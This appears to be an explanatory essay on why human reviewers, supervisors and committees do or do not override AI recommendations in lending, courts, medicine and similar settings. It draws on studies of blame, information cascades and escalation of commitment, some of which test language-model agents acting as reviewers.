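She also expects that a default after an override would lead to an inquiry, whereas colleagues would treat a default on a recommended loan as bad luck. If this makes the default feel 50% worse, Δ is 200,000 euros and her limit falls from 7% to about 4.8%. Her estimate of 5% is above that, so she follows the system and refuses the loan, even though she thinks it is almost certainly wrong about this firm.

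This differs from automation bias because the analyst has looked for contrary evidence, found it and believed it. Her memo to the supervisor may still support refusal, in which case nobody at the later stages will learn about the contract or her doubts.

The same thing can happen without the threat of an inquiry. McLaughlin and Spiess show that prospect theory leads to the same equation if the reviewer judges results against what following the recommendation would have brought and weighs losses more heavily than gains. In the packaging firm's case, she would need to weigh losses one and a half times as heavily as gains.

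They also consider a burden that falls on the reviewer with every override, whether or not it proves right. This describes a rule requiring written reasons more closely. Under such a rule, a reviewer may follow a recommendation that she knows for certain is wrong. For the packaging firm, any burden that the analyst values at more than 8,500 euros would stop the override. This figure is small relative to the million-euro loan because the override is, on average, only slightly better than refusal.

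McLaughlin and Spiess prove that adherence rises or stays the same as the extra cost Δ grows. They also show that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none, because it discourages the reviewer from acting on what only she knows. These results are about a model, and the size of Δ in a real bank is an open question.

The extra penalty for overriding a recommendation probably depends on the direction of the override. A loan that defaults appears in the bank's accounts, but the bank never learns whether a firm it refused would have repaid. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about judges who jail low-risk defendants and managers who reject good applicants, since nobody observes what the defendants or applicants would have done. An analyst who turns down a recommended loan is therefore safer than one who grants a loan against advice. If so, analysts may still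 often refuse recommended loans but stop granting loans against advice, and a bank that tracks a single override rate for all its loans will not notice.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer's fear of being blamed for an override may or may not be justified. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants, all based on scenarios about processing bank loans. Participants read that a team of two had made a harmful error, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. For some participants the team was a human and an AI system, and for others it was two humans.

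Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so both when judging someone else and when imagining themselves in the job, where people normally try to shift blame. This is probably because they saw the AI as less autonomous, so the person seemed to be the one with a real choice. The experiments were not preregistered, and people may react differently to an imagined scenario than an employer would to a real loss.

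The results of Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that following a recommendation protects reviewers from blame less than they may hope, since observers blame the human even when the AI shared the work. A reviewer who understood this would have one fewer reason to defer. The results do not measure Δ, however, because the study did not compare people who had followed the AI with people who had overruled it.

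McLaughlin and Spiess argue that errors made after rejecting advice attract more scrutiny. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment did not deviate from accepted practice, and a manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the algorithm had endorsed the candidate. These arguments are plausible, but McLaughlin and Spiess offer no measurements to support their assumption, so it remains unsettled whether reviewers are blamed more for overriding than for complying. Reviewers act on what they expect, so a belief that overriding is dangerous would deter them just as much if it were false.

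### What judges, screeners and admissions officers do

If these pressures always prevailed, professionals would rarely depart from a recommendation. Field studies show that many of them do so often.

The best-studied case is the American judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many courts give judges a risk score, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts from a defendant's age, charges and record whether he will miss court or offend again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges this score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the trial had a sample of 1,891 and that judges given the recommendations decided in line with them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting new offences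 did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score.

The judges went against the score in 30% of decisions, a high override rate by most standards. They would probably have decided most of the other 70% the same way without the score, since supplying it changed little, so their agreement is not evidence of deference. Some of the overrides may also have been wise, because the 2020 analysis suggested that the score's recommendations were harsher than necessary.

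Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence offenders, and these scores tend to be high for young people. Judges often departed from the recommendations in favour of young defendants. This corrected a bias and, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist such tools, prevented some of the longer sentences that strict adherence would have produced. Kentucky recommended lenient treatment for defendants with low scores, but judges ignored this advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which added to bias.

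Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied which judges are good at overriding an algorithm's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges and a statistical model of how each judge decides. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, and others made worse ones. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose files showed aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample of judges is small, but the results suggest that people override well when they pick the right facts out of the file.

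Child-welfare screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which screeners sometimes saw incorrect risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is strong evidence that people at the first stage don't simply accept whatever they see, because the scores were known to be wrong and the approval requirement made disagreeing harder.

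Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Officers influenced by the score should have favoured applicants for whom they saw the higher of the two.

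Showing the higher score raised an applicant's probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The true effect might still matter to applicants, because the margin of error allows an increase of about one percentage point and applicants in this group had only about a 4% chance of admission to begin with. The study also recorded only the final decision, so the score could have swayed a first reader and lost its influence later. Officers used the score mainly to decide which applications to read early or look at again. They did not have to accept or reject it, as a credit analyst must with a loan recommendation.

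### Experiments with wrong recommendations

Experiments give a less reassuring picture. In them, researchers can plant an error and watch whether the reviewer corrects it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that another person had given the mark, and others that an AI had. In a version described by the technology site Silicon Canals, the work was worth eight points but was marked five, and the screen showed everything needed to spot the mistake. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark when they thought it came from an AI.

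Both groups saw the same wrong number, so anchoring on it cannot explain the difference between them, and the label must have mattered. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the teachers did not think highly of AI. Attitudes can matter, since Beck and colleagues found that the participants most sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. But a profession's general distrust of AI is not enough to make its members check a particular result.

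Wrong advice can also affect specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

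*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a good system deteriorates. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, and told them it had been 96% accurate in tests. But its accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, which many people expect to protect independent judgement.

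The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its answer. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct classification there was an override. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first overrode it 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had judged for themselves first.

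The second group's reaction to disagreement with the AI may explain this. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in it dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were the ones making mistakes. Only six of the 48 physicians said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

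More than a third of these participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. In the last block, the researchers also combined the sound of one recording with the image of another as an extra warning sign, which makes it harder to say what caused the results there. The participants could not examine a patient or consult a medical history, so a doctor on a ward has more grounds for an override, though usually less time to consider it.

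The ad-review study compared reviews of 60 ads with and without AI findings. Most reviewers who could see the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two who could not see them did so in 26% on average. One of these two had marked 57% of scenes when reviewing the same ads two weeks earlier with the findings visible, but marked 19% without them. Taking longer did not close the gap. Under the company's rules, one scene with a wrong product is enough to reject an ad, so the findings could determine whether an ad was rejected even though a person made every mark.

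Agarwaal and colleagues cannot tell how many of the additional marks were right. The AI may have pointed out small defects that people overlook, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, and it may also have led reviewers to mark defects that were not there. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product checker's flags in the main study, but fewer than half of its flags were correct in a separate test on scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The ads in the main study probably contained more defects than the test scenes, which would account for some of the gap.

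### Why override rates differ so widely

The same ad reviewers, using the same page, rejected only 25% of the product findings but 82% of the findings about pronunciation, so a reviewer's override rate is not fixed. A likely reason is that people override bad advice more readily when it is easy to check. Anyone can check a pronunciation by listening to it, whereas checking a product means comparing a moving image with a set of catalogue photographs.

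Reviewers also differ in how much they know that is missing from the system's data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied bail hearings held without AI advice in Harris County, Texas, and looked for rulings that no simple formula could predict. In every such case they checked by hand, the cause was an error in the records, a charge from another county, or a detail from the hearing that was not in the database. A judge who knew such a fact would have good reason to override a score calculated from the database. The physicians with headphones had no comparable information, which may be one reason they did worse than the child-welfare screeners.

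Some overrides reflect a disagreement about aims. Virginia's judges may have accepted that young defendants were more likely to reoffend and still thought they should get lighter sentences because of their age. Judges also disagree with each other. In Harris County, different judges reached the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time, so no single recommendation could have matched them all.

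The personal consequences of an override also differ. A judge has independent authority and expects to use it, while a junior analyst may have a manager who tracks how often she overrides. No study described here isolates this factor, and the child-welfare screeners overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Still, this difference is a reason for caution in applying results from courtrooms to banks.

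### Overrides that make decisions worse

Many overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the first part of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was 90% accurate and the physicians who used it were 81% accurate, so patients would have been better off if the physicians had always agreed with it. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention would help most.

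People can also give an algorithm too little weight, and automation bias does not appear in every study. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Their review finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences declined over time.

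A low override rate can mean that reviewers are deferring to the system, or that the system is good and they agree with it. Suppose a system handles 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 950 right, and two reviewers each override 50 of its recommendations, a rate of 5%. A careful reviewer overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones, so all 1,000 decisions are right. A careless reviewer overrides 50 at random, which corrects two or three errors and spoils about 47 good decisions, leaving roughly 905 right.

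To tell these reviewers apart, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong, and then compare how often each reviewer overrides wrong recommendations and right ones. Beck and colleagues could do this because experts had already established the correct figures. A bank can eventually do it for the loans it grants, once borrowers have repaid or defaulted, but it will usually never learn whether the firms it refused on the system's advice would have repaid.

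## What supervisors and committees add, and what they do not

If the first reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, a supervisor and a committee can still override it. But people who sign later usually know that others have already approved, and it is reasonable for them to take that into account. Their approvals are therefore not necessarily separate checks, and all three approvals together may provide no more information than the AI recommendation alone.

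### How approvals stop adding information

Economists call this an information cascade. It begins when what a person can infer from earlier decisions outweighs their own evidence, so their best choice is the same whatever that evidence suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described such cascades in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research.

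In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has one private piece of evidence, which is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so Bob can work out what it was. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

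Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Bob's probably was too. Together these outweigh her own evidence, so she adopts even if hers is unfavourable. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. He and everyone after him adopt as well, though all their decisions may be based only on Ann's evidence and a coin toss.

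A cascade starts even sooner if Ann's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's, because Bob then follows her regardless of his own evidence. An AI system that is more accurate than any single reviewer has Ann's position in a layered decision.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system that recommends paying or refusing each claim and is right 80% of the time. An analyst, a supervisor and a committee chair review each claim in turn. Each has independent evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The odds that a recommendation is right start at 4 to 1. If the analyst's evidence contradicts it, the odds fall to

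4 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1.

The recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong, so she approves it. She would also have approved it if her evidence had agreed with it, so the supervisor learns nothing from her approval. The supervisor and then the chair face the same odds and also approve. They catch no errors, and 20% of decisions are wrong, the same share as if nobody had reviewed them.

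If the three reviewers pool their evidence instead, the best decision depends on how many of them have evidence against the recommendation.

| Reviewers with contrary evidence | Odds that the recommendation is right | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 1 | Approve |
| One | 9.3 to 1 | Approve |
| Two | 1.7 to 1 | Approve |
| Three | 0.31 to 1 | Override |

All three have contrary evidence in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of the cases where the AI is wrong, and in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the cases where it is right. The total error rate becomes

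0.2 × (1 − 0.343) + 0.8 × 0.027 = 15.3%.

In 1,000 claims, the reviewers correct about 69 of the AI's 200 errors and wrongly overturn about 22 of its correct decisions. If each reviewer instead voted on personal evidence alone and a majority of two could override the AI, 21.6% of decisions would be wrong, compared with 20% with no review at all, because the vote gives no weight to the more accurate AI.

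### When the example's assumptions fail

The example assumes that everyone knows how accurate the AI and the reviewers are, and that reviewers reason correctly and pass on their verdicts without reasons. If the analyst records her doubt and the supervisor's evidence also contradicts the recommendation, the odds fall to about 0.7 to 1, and the supervisor has good grounds to override. Cascades are fragile in that a little new evidence can end one. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the legal scholar Eric Talley's argument that cascades between courts need rather special conditions, partly because judges explain their decisions in writing.

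Someone still has to bring the new evidence. Other researchers in the same review point out that the US Supreme Court rarely examines questions on which the lower courts agree, so a wrong precedent can last a long time. A company that sends only disputed cases to its committee has the same weakness, because a cascade produces no disputes.

The example also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the earlier lending example, a default costs the bank far more than refusing a good loan, so the bank should refuse any loan with a default risk above about 7%. With this threshold, a single doubt may be enough to stop a recommended loan. Cascades of refusal also start more easily, because even good news about a firm may leave the risk above 7%.

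Kidney transplants in the United States show how refusals can build up. Doctors offer a donated kidney to one patient after another. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2010 study of this queue, which found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse, so usable kidneys went to waste. By contrast, the judges and screeners described earlier often departed from risk scores. The theory suggests that this can help later reviewers, because someone who overrates their own evidence acts on it more often and so reveals it to the next person.

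### Reviewers who share evidence or blind spots

Pooling works only if the reviewers' evidence is independent. If all three form their opinions from the same summary of a claim, they will always agree, and their three doubts amount to one piece of evidence. A committee that treats them as three independent doubts will override the AI whenever the summary looks bad. This corrects 70% of the AI's errors but reverses 30% of its good decisions, so the total error rate is 30%, compared with 20% without review.

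Reviewers may also share the AI's blind spots. Suppose half of the AI's errors come from facts missing from every record, such as income a claimant never declared, and all three reviewers see nothing wrong in these cases. Overriding the AI when all three doubt it would then catch about 17% of its errors instead of 34%, and the total error rate would be 18.7%. If missing facts caused more than about 69% of the errors, the reviewers would be wrong more often than right even when all three doubted the AI, so they would add nothing.

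How an organisation arranges its reviewers affects how independent they are. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Khanna and Slezak in which employees either announce their recommendations to each other in turn or report separately to a manager. Employees who hear each other tend to follow the first speakers. They also put less effort into investigating because they can rely on their colleagues' work. Separate reports avoid both problems if the company can cheaply keep employees from conferring. But if every employee has seen the same AI recommendation, separate reports may still repeat it.

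### How the file narrows on its way up

Later reviewers also tend to have less evidence than earlier ones. The analyst in the loan example reads the manufacturing firm's accounts and hears that its largest customer may leave. Her memo mentions "some dependence on a major customer". The supervisor's cover note gives the score and the analyst's recommendation to approve. The committee sees one line in a list of forty loans, with two signatures beside it. Although nobody has lied, the committee does not see the fact that might have justified an override.

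Some doubts never enter the file. If the analyst who refused the packaging firm against her own judgement did not record her doubts, her supervisor will read her signature as an independent judgement that the system was right. Cases can also drop out altogether before the final stage. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) points out that if a company interviews only one or two applicants from a minority group, it can hire them all at a fair final stage and still not make the whole process fair.

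Researchers can measure this loss most precisely when AI systems fill the senior roles, because they can control exactly what evidence the systems receive. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the written evidence from real UK parliamentary inquiries and asked them to write the committee's report. They had added two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted period, to each of two witnesses' main claims. When the reports cited these claims, they left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Reminding the models of the chair's duties reduced the average from 47% to 33%. These rates are better for comparing models than as exact measurements, because the human judges who checked the labels disagreed widely about what counted as a lost limitation.

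A conclusion passed up the chain can do more damage than a lack of detail. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report. Another AI, the auditor, then had to identify the step where a fault had entered. It almost always named a step that one of the agents had suggested. In one set of simulations, it found the right step in only 4.1% of the cases where no agent had suggested it. When it read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the right step in 60.3% of those same cases.

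Arslan then deleted only the clause in which each agent named the suspected step. Accuracy rose to 45.2% in the cases where the agents were wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had suggested the right step. Removing conclusions therefore helps when the lower level is unreliable and can hurt when it is reliable. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the benefit was larger and there was no clear harm. Arslan did not test people, so it is an inference that a credit committee would also judge more independently if it read the analyst's observations before her recommendation.

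### When AI drafts the memo or does a later review

If the system that scored a loan also drafts the memo about it, the memo adds no evidence about the loan unless it draws on information that the score did not use, even though it can look like a second opinion. The system also chooses which facts to include, so a supervisor who edits the draft may improve the wording without learning what it omits.

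An AI that reviews an earlier AI's recommendation may add little if it has the same evidence. Xie and colleagues also simulated decisions on papers submitted to a scientific conference. One AI agent recommended accepting or rejecting each paper, and a second, which could read the same paper, reviews and author response, made the final decision. In one test, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases. If the models had read only the paper, 31% would have gone that way. The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override recommendations based only on counting the reviewers' votes, it agreed in 891 of 939.

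The same models did much better at catching an error they could look up. When the researchers planted a false statement about a case's history in one lawyer's arguments but left the correct record in the file, the models repeated the error in only 2.9% of their rulings. These were real US Supreme Court cases, so the models may have memorised some of them. Still, the contrast suggests that a later AI review is most useful for checking specific claims against original records.

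Using a different model as the reviewer can also help. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model solve 100 difficult mathematics problems and revise its answer whenever a reviewer rejected it. Without review, the model got 52 right. A reviewer from another company's family of models raised this to 64 and spoiled no correct answers. When the model reviewed its own work, it got 58 right, which could be due to chance. It also rejected 35% of its correct answers. A much weaker reviewer changed none of the final answers but doubled the amount of computing. This was a small pilot on problems with definite answers, and models from different companies may still have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

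### Whether groups persist more than individuals

A committee may also have to decide whether to continue something it approved earlier. Groups can escalate their commitment to a failing project, even though a single sceptical member could point out that it is failing. Using a version of Staw's investment exercise, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) found in *Escalation of commitment in individual and group decision making* that groups that had made the first choice put more money into the failing division than groups that had inherited it, much as individuals did. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* also reports that groups escalated when they were responsible for an earlier investment.

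Later work suggests that groups can be worse than individuals at abandoning a failing course of action. Whyte (1993), in *Escalating commitment in individual and group decision making*, found that groups persisted more often than individuals and to a greater degree, and attributed this to how people respond to losses. In an interview with the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, the researcher Donald Hantula described a study of business students in which escalation lasted longer in groups, whether or not the members had worked together before. Escalation was greater when members' private choices were further from the group's decision, so disagreement within a group did not reduce it.

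Majority voting may explain part of the difference. Suppose 60% of managers would keep funding a failing project if each decided alone. A committee of seven who vote independently and decide by majority would continue 71% of the time. If only 40% of managers would continue, the committee would do so 29% of the time. Voting exaggerates whichever view is more common, even if nobody changes their mind. Groups could therefore escalate more than individuals in one experiment and less in another.

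None of these experiments involved AI, and the doubts about Staw's original result apply to them too. If the preference effect extends to AI advice, a persuasive recommendation could give most committee members the same initial view, and voting would then strengthen that view. Replacing some members would help only if the new ones had not already formed the same view.

### Escalation in language models

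Some organisations may hand parts of this process to groups of AI agents, which raises the question of whether language models escalate too. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the model did Staw's exercise alone, it showed no sign of the human tendency to give a failing division more money after choosing it oneself. It gave the division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had made the original choice, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had.

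The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals who had to decide together. In another experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and gave that division 69% of the money on average. But this executive also had stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's college fees to pay, so some of the persistence may have been self-interest.

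The difference between equals and advisers is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Barkett and colleagues do not say how large an allocation had to be to count as escalation, and the experiment on discussion had no condition in which one model decided alone. Some of the figures also conflict. The consumer division's average share of the money is given as 46.2% with an adviser and 99.2% between equals, which would give an overall average of about 73%, but the reported figure is 48.7%. In a separate experiment, the model supported an executive's plan to move money away from a successful division in 86% of trials, but away from a failing one in only 13%. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model reasons well about costs and benefits when it acts as an individual.

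Most later tests of single models found that they resist sunk costs in simple investment questions. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and cites another study that found weak or negligible effects in eight models. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev refused to invest in a poor project in all 2,000 trials, but mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% or less to between 6% and 9%. This could matter to an organisation whose software acts on the probability instead of the choice.

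Newer models do tend to persist with an unproductive approach when they have a history of unsuccessful work. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave AI agents a research question and a record of ten unsuccessful searches. Compared with an equally long record of neutral searches, this made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points for seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, and 64 points for the other. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, a new AI agent that takes over a failing case with the old agent's notes may persist with the same approach, because the effect does not depend on responsibility for the earlier work.

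None of these later tests repeats the comparison between equals and advisers, so it remains unclear whether current models would behave as o4-mini did. Other research on groups of agents gives some reason for concern. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents that had to choose between two colleagues for 50 rounds of work often settled on one within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and never reconsidered. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a study of simulated juries, recommends comparing each AI panel member's final vote with its first. If the votes match, the discussion may have changed nothing, although correct first votes should also stay the same. An organisation can tell these cases apart by giving the panel some decisions with known answers and counting how many wrong first votes the discussion corrects.

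## How later approvals and spending close off an override

Evidence that a recommendation was wrong tends to come late, when it is hardest to act on. Before the bank lends to the manufacturing firm, it has only forecasts of the firm's sales. A year later it has the actual figures, but by then it has signed a contract and paid out most of the money.

Approvals make an override harder even before any money moves. Once the committee has agreed to lend, the firm may order machines and turn away other lenders, so a bank that changes its mind harms a customer and may break a promise. Objecting also becomes harder for staff, because the analyst could have disagreed with the software alone in the first week, but a payment officer who objects six months later is also disagreeing with the analyst, the supervisor and the committee.

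### What happened at Sony Ericsson

The closest field evidence comes from product development, where many companies fund projects in stages. *Managing innovation step by step approach rarely yields better performance*, an article from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, describes the method. Each stage ends with a gate, where the company releases more money only if the project has met its goals for that stage. In principle, the company can start a doubtful project cheaply and cancel it if the evidence turns out badly.

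*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) reports that projects at Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones, could escalate through the process meant to keep early commitments small. It describes three patterns in how the company handled business cases, which set out what a product should cost and earn.

Business cases were hard to disprove in the early stages because nobody can know how a phone will sell before its price, rivals and final features are settled. A sceptic could call a sales forecast optimistic but had little evidence to refute it.

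Better information became available in the later stages, but people were increasingly focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the business case. A gate offers little protection in these conditions, because reviewers may compare a nearly finished product with a forecast that nobody has revised since the project began.

Some business cases did get worse on revision. A negative revision drew more attention from the rest of the organisation, and this attention appeared to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser word this finding cautiously. Another possible explanation is that a company may pay most attention to its most important projects, which it would be reluctant to cancel anyway.

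If attention does protect failing projects, one reason may be that it prompts people to try to rescue them. Mähring and Keil argue in *Information Technology Project Escalation* that remedies that repeatedly fail to match the underlying problem sustain escalation. A bank would make this mistake if it gave the manufacturing firm six more months to repay when the firm's problem was that it had lost its largest customer.

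Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company. Two companies are a small sample, but the projects and budgets were real, unlike those in most escalation experiments.

Neither case involved AI recommendations, and the three findings do not apply to them equally. The first applies least to routine decisions. A new phone has no track record, but a bank can check how often firms with a given credit score have defaulted, so a sceptic at stage 1 at least knows the model's usual error rate. Knowing that rate helps less with an unusual borrower, and not at all when a company asks an AI system whether to enter a market where nobody has sold anything before. The forecast is then as hard to disprove as a manager's.

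People can lose interest in updating a case whether a person or an AI made the original recommendation, so the second finding probably applies to AI recommendations too. Software could reduce the problem, because a bank can rerun its credit model before every instalment without waiting for a manager to reopen the file. But the new score will be no better than the old one unless someone has entered new data, and it won't affect a payment that goes out before anyone reads it.

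The third finding seems most relevant to large, visible decisions. Senior managers notice when a major product is in trouble, but in a bank with 10,000 small loans, a falling score may go unnoticed. Those loans are more likely to continue through neglect than because somebody is trying to save them.

### Nearness to completion and money already spent

Laboratory experiments also suggest that people become attached to finishing a project. Garland's 1990 experiment on budgets, mentioned earlier, may have mixed this effect with the effect of money already spent. Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the two in decisions about a research project, and further investment seemed to be driven by information about progress rather than about money spent.

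In *Too Close to Quit* (1998), Garland and Conlon repeated this work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Participants were much more willing to invest when a project was nearly complete, and the usual sunk-cost effect did not appear. Garland and Conlon explain this as goal substitution, in which finishing the project gradually replaces the original aim, such as making a profit.

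In a later experiment by Boehne and Paese, participants considered a project that was either 10% or 90% complete and had cost either a little or a lot. Ting (2009) reports in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* that participants were willing to invest more when the project was 90% complete but not when it was 10% complete, and that the amount already spent made no difference.

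In Ting's own experiments, people who had spent more were less likely to continue when progress was the same. People also valued a goal more as they came closer to it, and valued the alternatives less once they had committed themselves. For a loan, refusal would then look worse to the payment officer than it did to the analyst, even if nothing about the borrower had changed.

Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, suggest that a dislike of risk or of losses could explain the same pattern in their real-money experiment. But Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, proposed that sunk costs and the need to complete a project each push people to continue, separately and in combination, and found support for this in responses from 340 participants.

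These experiments are better evidence of what makes people continue than of whether continuing is a mistake. Ting points out that the studies of completion did not examine what participants would gain by finishing. People near the end may also continue because they are more confident that they will finish, which is a sensible reason.

The cost of finishing also falls as a project progresses. Suppose a company approves a project that will cost 1 million euros because an AI system forecasts it will be worth 1.2 million. The company then learns the project will be worth only 800,000. If the company has spent nothing, it should cancel, because finishing would lose 200,000. If it has already spent 300,000 that it cannot recover, it should finish, because another 700,000 will complete a project worth 800,000. An override is worth making only until the company has spent 200,000.

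People can also make the opposite mistake. Ting describes research by Heath in which people treated the expected payoff as a budget and stopped when their total spending threatened to exceed it. A manager who did this in the example would abandon the project after spending 800,000 euros, even though another 200,000 would have completed it.

Goal substitution may be a particular problem for loans because paying out the money can feel like finishing the job. A payment team that has released nine of ten instalments has nearly finished its own task, but the bank profits only if the firm repays over the following years. This is an inference, and some evidence suggests that people who take over a goal pursue it less stubbornly. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) cites two experiments in which people persisted most with goals they had set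 themselves, less with goals others assigned them, and least with goals they inherited.

No published study appears to have followed one AI recommendation through successive stages of the same decision and recorded how often people overrode it at each. The nearest equivalent is an older experiment without AI, *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, in which Schmidt and Calantone asked managers to decide at each stage whether to continue a hypothetical product. Managers continued more often when the product was highly innovative than when it was a modest improvement, and rated its chances of success more highly, although the financial data were identical. In a similar experiment, researchers could describe the same project to every manager and vary whether an AI system or a colleague had recommended it.

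### The loan through five stages

Without such a study, an example with invented figures can at least show how the costs and the evidence interact. The example uses the million-euro loan again, but now the analyst has not heard that the firm's largest customer may leave. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

As before, an override is worth making for the bank when *p* × *L* exceeds *c* + *r*. The probability that the recommendation is wrong, *p*, starts at 5%, rises to 25% at stage 4, when the customer leaves, and reaches 60% at stage 5, when the firm misses a repayment. The loss the bank can still avoid, *L*, falls once the bank starts paying out the loan. The bank's own costs of overriding, *c* + *r*, start with a few hours of the analyst's time and later include penalties and legal fees. The illustration assumes that a safer borrower wants the same money, so the bank loses no profit by turning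 this firm down.

The last column subtracts the personal cost, *b*, from the bank's gain, which assumes that employees care about the bank's money as much as their own.

| Stage | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *c* + *r* | *b* | Bank's gain from an override | Gain after personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2. Supervision | 0.08 | 400 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 7 |
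| 3. Approval | 0.10 | 400 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| 4. Payment | 0.25 | 250 | 62.5 | 60 | 40 | 2.5 | −37.5 |
| 5. Monitoring | 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 90 | 50 | −54 | −104 |

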